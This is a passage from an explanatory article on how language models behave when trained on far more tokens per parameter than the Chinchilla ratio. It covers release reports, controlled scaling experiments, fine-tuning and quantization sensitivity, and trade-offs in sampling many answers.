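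Meta changed the data during the Llama 3 405B run too, and used similar recipes for the smaller models. It added more mathematics, non-English text and recent web pages, and reduced the share of text it later judged to be low quality. In a separate test of changing the data late in training, Meta trained Llama 3 8B on the GSM8K training problems while lowering the learning rate. The model's score on held-out GSM8K problems improved by 24%, while the 405B model hardly improved. Meta left benchmark training sets out of the final stage for the released models.

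Developers usually train each size only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. Ben Allal and colleagues said their single run cost about $250,000, which ruled out several full runs with different data schedules. Between 8T and 10T tokens, their loss jumped for reasons they never identified. It stayed high even after they went back and skipped the data involved, although most benchmark scores recovered by 10T.

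### Gains between generations

Comparing two generations of models avoids the problem of judging a run by its last stage, but brings in other differences. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on up to 36T tokens, twice the 18T it reported for Qwen2.5. *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for base models of similar sizes on MMLU and on MATH, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models | MMLU | MATH |
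|---|---|---|
| 0.5B and 0.6B | 47.5 → 52.8 | 19.5 → 32.4 |
| 1.5B and 1.7B | 60.9 → 62.6 | 35.0 → 43.5 |
| 7B and 8B | 74.2 → 76.9 | 49.8 → 60.8 |
| 14B and 14B | 79.7 → 81.1 | 55.6 → 62.0 |
| 32B and 32B | 83.3 → 83.6 | 57.7 → 61.6 |

Every model improved, and the smallest, Qwen3 0.6B, improved the most, although it is also about 20% larger than its predecessor. All of them gained much more in mathematics than on MMLU, which suggests that the added science, reasoning and synthetic text explains part of the improvement. The Qwen team attributed its largest model's performance to the data, training strategy and model design together.

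The same difficulty affects the Llama generations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the gains over earlier versions mainly to better, more diverse data and larger-scale training. The losses of Llama 2 and Llama 3 aren't directly comparable either, because Llama 3's tokens are longer on average (3.94 characters versus 3.17 in Meta's sample of English), and longer tokens are generally harder to predict.

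*Small Language Models* (2024), a survey of models from many developers, found only a weak correlation between training tokens and accuracy, especially above 1T tokens, and concluded that data quality often matters more than quantity. But the models were trained on different data, so the comparison does not separate the effects of quantity and quality. Longer training on the same data could still bring a steady benefit.

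### Karpathy's forecast

In April 2024, Andrej Karpathy said Meta's results suggested that most language models in use were undertrained by a factor of perhaps 100 to 1,000 or more, according to The Decoder's *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"*. He accepted the Chinchilla ratio as compute-optimal, but his claim was about how long a model can keep improving before it converges, regardless of how much compute that takes.

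For Llama 2 7B, trained on 2T tokens, a factor of 100 to 1,000 would mean 200T to 2,000T tokens, or roughly 29,000 to 290,000 per parameter. Liquid AI has since trained a model on 80,000 tokens per parameter, but at 350M parameters it is one-twentieth the size of Llama 2 7B. Qwen3 8B is closer in size, but it was trained on at most 36T tokens, only 18 times Llama 2's total. Karpathy's comment is best treated as a forecast without a precise endpoint, since he did not say how small the gains must become for a model to count as converged.

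## What controlled experiments show about longer training

Since release reports can't isolate the effect of longer training, researchers have trained many small models that differ mainly in size and number of training tokens. In most of these experiments, the loss keeps falling far beyond the Chinchilla ratio, but by less with each doubling of tokens. Some of the improvement can disappear when developers modify the model after pretraining.

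### Whether the loss keeps falling

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, trained 47 models with 151M to 6B parameters on web text and code, without repeating any data. They trained the smallest model in 12 separate runs, from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Its loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, or about 1.5T tokens in total. Average scores on a broad set of benchmarks rose as the loss fell.

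The evidence for very long training comes almost entirely from the 151M model. The 367M model reached 1,000 tokens per parameter, the 749M and 2.5B models stopped at 500, and the 6B model had a single run at 20. The longest run of the 151M model used a batch size (the amount of text processed in each training step) six times that of its other runs, so its loss is not strictly comparable with theirs.

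In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) asked whether small experiments could predict the results of long training. They trained 104 models with 11M to 6.9B parameters on three datasets. They fitted a formula to five small runs and used it to predict the loss of a 1.4B model trained on 900B tokens, or 640 per parameter. The prediction was within 0.7% of the measured loss, although the large run took 300 times as much compute as the small ones combined. Their predictions of average benchmark error were also fairly close, but those for individual benchmarks were often far off.

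Both teams found that loss fell with additional compute at about the same rate whether models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter or several hundred. In that comparison, however, model size grows along with the number of tokens, so the result does not show that a model of fixed size, such as an 8B model trained on more and more tokens, would keep improving at the same rate.

### Small models that got worse

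*Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) reports a case in which longer training did harm. The study examined Pythia, a family of open models trained on 300B tokens each. Pythia's developers released checkpoints, or saved copies, from throughout training. In models with up to 410M parameters, the loss fell, then rose late in training. The final version of Pythia-160M answered 73.4% of questions correctly on SciQ, a set of science questions, compared with 79.6% for its best checkpoint, even though a falling learning rate normally gives the final checkpoint an advantage.

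Godey and colleagues attributed the problem to the models' small width. A language model's last layer turns a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A list of a few hundred numbers limits which combinations of scores the model can produce for tens of thousands of tokens, a constraint known as the softmax bottleneck. To test this explanation, the team froze several larger models and trained new output layers of restricted rank, which has the same effect as shortening the list. Predictions became noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000. In the small Pythia models, the output layer also changed abruptly around when the loss rose.

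The bottleneck can explain why a small model stops improving, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model loses ability it already had. The evidence linking it to the rise in loss is correlational. Narrow models also don't always deteriorate. The 151M model of Sardana and colleagues had a width of 768, below the suggested threshold, and improved up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, whereas Pythia-160M was trained on only about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

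The experiments differed in ways that might explain the conflicting results. Godey and colleagues followed checkpoints within one run per model size, while Sardana and colleagues compared the end points of separate runs. The data and training settings also differed. The decline may therefore come from how the Pythia models were trained. Retraining them with one setting changed at a time would test this directly.

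### How fast the gains shrink

Huang and colleagues, whose survey of 257 models appears above, measured how the gains from longer training change at a fixed model size. The table gives losses for their 134M model, for which they tuned the learning rate and another training setting separately at each amount of unique data. The ratios count only the 85M parameters outside the embedding tables. Counting all parameters would lower them by 37%, for example from 400 to about 253.

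| Tokens per non-embedding parameter | Loss, all fresh text | Gain from last doubling | Loss, four epochs on a quarter of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 2.693 | | |
| 25 | 2.600 | 0.093 | |
| 50 | 2.528 | 0.072 | 2.548 |
| 100 | 2.469 | 0.060 | 2.483 |
| 200 | 2.423 | 0.045 | 2.429 |
| 400 | 2.389 | 0.034 | 2.390 |

The model improved with every doubling, but each gain was about a fifth smaller than the one before. This is slower than the log-linear improvement Meta reported for Llama 3. If every doubling had lowered the loss as much as the first, the loss at 400 tokens per parameter would have been 2.23 instead of 2.39. The 271M model showed the same pattern.

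Huang and colleagues fitted a formula that helps explain the slowdown. For an ordinary model it is

L = 0.5 + (S³·⁷⁵ + T³·⁷⁵)^(1/3.75)

where S depends only on the model's size and T only on its training tokens. S is 1.75/n⁰·¹¹², with n the non-embedding parameters in hundreds of millions, and T is 1.40/d⁰·¹²⁶, with d the tokens in tens of billions. Because of the high exponent, the larger of the two terms largely determines the loss. For the 134M model, S is always about 1.79, while T falls from 1.86 at 12.5 tokens per parameter to 1.20 at 400. At first the two terms matter about equally, but by 400 tokens per parameter the model's size is the main limit.

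With unlimited text, T would shrink to zero and the loss would approach 0.5 + 1.79, or about 2.29. At 400 tokens per parameter, the 134M model is within 0.10 of that floor. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues also implies a floor, but it adds the two terms, which Huang and colleagues found left an error about three times as large.

A larger model can reach a lower minimum loss. For the 271M model, the formula predicts a loss of 2.175 at 1,000 tokens per non-embedding parameter and 2.134 at 16,000, so doubling the training tokens four times would reduce the loss by only 0.041. The 778M model reached 2.088 after just 34B tokens. By this estimate, the 271M model could not match it even with 3.3T tokens, nearly 100 times as many.

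The formula is better tested across model sizes than across very long runs. When fitted to models with up to 271M parameters, it predicted the losses of the 778M model to within 0.3%. But the estimate at 16,000 tokens per parameter goes 46 times beyond the longest run on fresh text for that size. The exact floor is also uncertain, because the constant 0.5 was the lowest value the researchers allowed in the fit.

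Sardana and colleagues likewise found that formulas fitted to shorter runs overestimated the benefit of longer training. They fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula first to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter and then to all their runs. For a 150M model going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, the first fit implies a drop in loss of about 0.24, and the second a drop of about 0.12. Neither fit described the longest runs of the 151M model well.

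Repeating text did surprisingly little harm in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. At 134M parameters, they estimated that four epochs were worth 3.0 to 3.9 epochs of fresh text. In the direct comparison in the last column of the table, repeating a quarter of the text four times at 50 tokens per parameter raised the loss by 0.020 compared with using all fresh text. At 400 tokens per parameter, the difference was 0.001, about the same as the variation between runs that differed only in random seed. These results cover only up to four epochs, so they do not show that a dataset can be repeated indefinitely.

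### Fine-tuning after long pretraining

A lower pretraining loss is useful only if the advantage lasts through later stages of development, such as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, for example to teach a model to follow instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model trained on 3T tokens. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after instruction tuning, the 3T-token checkpoint did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the 2.3T-token checkpoint. It scored about the same as a checkpoint trained on 1.5T tokens.

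The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in a 7B OLMo model trained on up to 3T tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. When they instead trained OLMo-1B to handle images, longer pretraining kept improving its performance on image tasks, but some of its other abilities got worse.

Springer and colleagues proposed that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its parameters. At first, the gains from further pretraining outweigh the added sensitivity, but eventually the damage from fine-tuning grows faster than the pretrained model improves.

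The OLMo checkpoints came from a single run, so those with more tokens also had a lower learning rate. To remove that difference, the team trained models with 15M to 90M parameters on 4B to 128B tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added the same amount of random noise to each model's parameters, the models trained longer degraded more. They then fine-tuned the 30M models on six tasks, using the best learning rate for each. With enough pretraining, the models got worse at predicting general web text after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks, and performance on the new task got worse for two. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning limited the damage but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

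In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argued that the falling learning rate during pretraining is a major cause of catastrophic overtraining. They measured sharpness, meaning how strongly a model's predictions change when its parameters change slightly. In SmolLM3-3B, whose learning rate was constant for most of training, sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. The damage from fine-tuning increased at the same point. They say this evidence does not prove causation.

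This explanation does not rule out an effect of token count. In Springer and colleagues' controlled tests, sensitivity rose with the number of tokens even though every run ended at a learning rate of zero. But longer runs of this kind also take more steps at low learning rates, so the effects of token count and learning rate remain hard to separate. Rofin and colleagues recommend fine-tuning with the smallest learning rate that still teaches the new task. In their tests on four 1B models, smaller rates preserved more of the original abilities at the same training loss on the fine-tuning data.

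### Storing parameters at lower precision

Users often compress open-weight models by quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. This saves memory but introduces small rounding errors. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) tested how a model's loss after quantization depends on training length. They trained models with 30M to 220M non-embedding parameters on 1.5B to 26B tokens, reaching nearly 1,000 tokens per parameter, and then quantized them.

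The increase in loss from quantization grew roughly as a power of tokens per parameter, and exponentially as the number of bits fell. At high enough ratios and low enough precision, a model trained on more text had a higher loss after quantization than one trained on less. Kumar and colleagues suggested that longer training packs more information into each parameter, so rounding does more damage. At a fixed number of tokens, quantization increased loss less in larger models.

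The learning rate complicates this result too. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) found that quantization errors in open models rose abruptly as the learning rate fell, regardless of how much data the models had been trained on. They concluded that learning-rate settings explain most of the apparent effect of dataset size in the earlier experiments. Averaging the parameters of several runs reduced the errors. If they are right, developers can limit these errors without training on fewer tokens, although a falling learning rate is also one reason loss improves late in a run.

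### Many attempts per question

Small overtrained models have a further advantage when a user can sample many answers and needs only one to be correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A smaller model may have a lower p but can make more attempts with the same compute. Roberts and colleagues accounted for this trade-off when choosing model size and training length. They evaluated 106 checkpoints with 5M to 901M parameters on eight tasks covering language, knowledge and reasoning. The checkpoints included 21 overtrained models that they trained themselves.

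In the main comparison, every model had the same training budget, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the same budget for answering. A 37M model could make about 27 attempts at each question, while a 901M model could make only about one. The compute formula implies that the 37M model was trained on about 115B tokens, or 3,100 per parameter. The table shows the chance of at least one correct answer, with model sizes in parentheses.

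| Task | Best overtrained model | Best model chosen by the Chinchilla approach |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37M) | 27.3% (455M) |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
| SciQ | 1.2% (37M) | 0.22% (611M) |
| SciQ, after fine-tuning | 66.8% (84M) | 57.6% (347M) |
| ARC-Easy (school science), after fine-tuning | 8.2% (37M) | 3.4% (455M) |

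The overtrained models did better on all eight tasks. They also kept their lead on the three tasks for which Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned the models, although the best training length became somewhat shorter. The shorter length fits the finding that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, but here that difficulty did not outweigh the benefit of using less compute per attempt.

The advantage depends on being able to recognize a correct answer. A programmer can run tests on 27 versions of a program, but someone asking a factual question may have no way to pick the right answer out of 27. The scores on some tasks were also very low. Before fine-tuning, the best overtrained model had a 0.14% chance of success on ARC-Easy and the other model had a 0.07% chance, so doubling the score made little practical difference.

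### Distance from released models

Released models below 1B parameters have the highest ratios of tokens to parameters, far above those tested in experiments at similar sizes. Qwen3 0.6B may have been trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. That is up to six times the ratio in the longest run by Sardana and colleagues, and up to 24 times as much text. The gap is wider between models of similar size. Sardana and colleagues trained their 749M model on 500 tokens per parameter and their 367M model on 1,000, while Liquid AI trained its 350M model on 80,000.

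The experiments provide less direct evidence for models the size of Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter. Gadre and colleagues trained their 6.9B models on only 20 tokens per parameter, and the largest model that Sardana and colleagues trained well past the Chinchilla ratio had 2.5B parameters and 500 tokens per parameter. For the largest dense models, the evidence is limited by model size instead. Llama 3.1 405B's 39 tokens per parameter are well within the range tested, but the model is nearly 60 times as large as any in the experiments.
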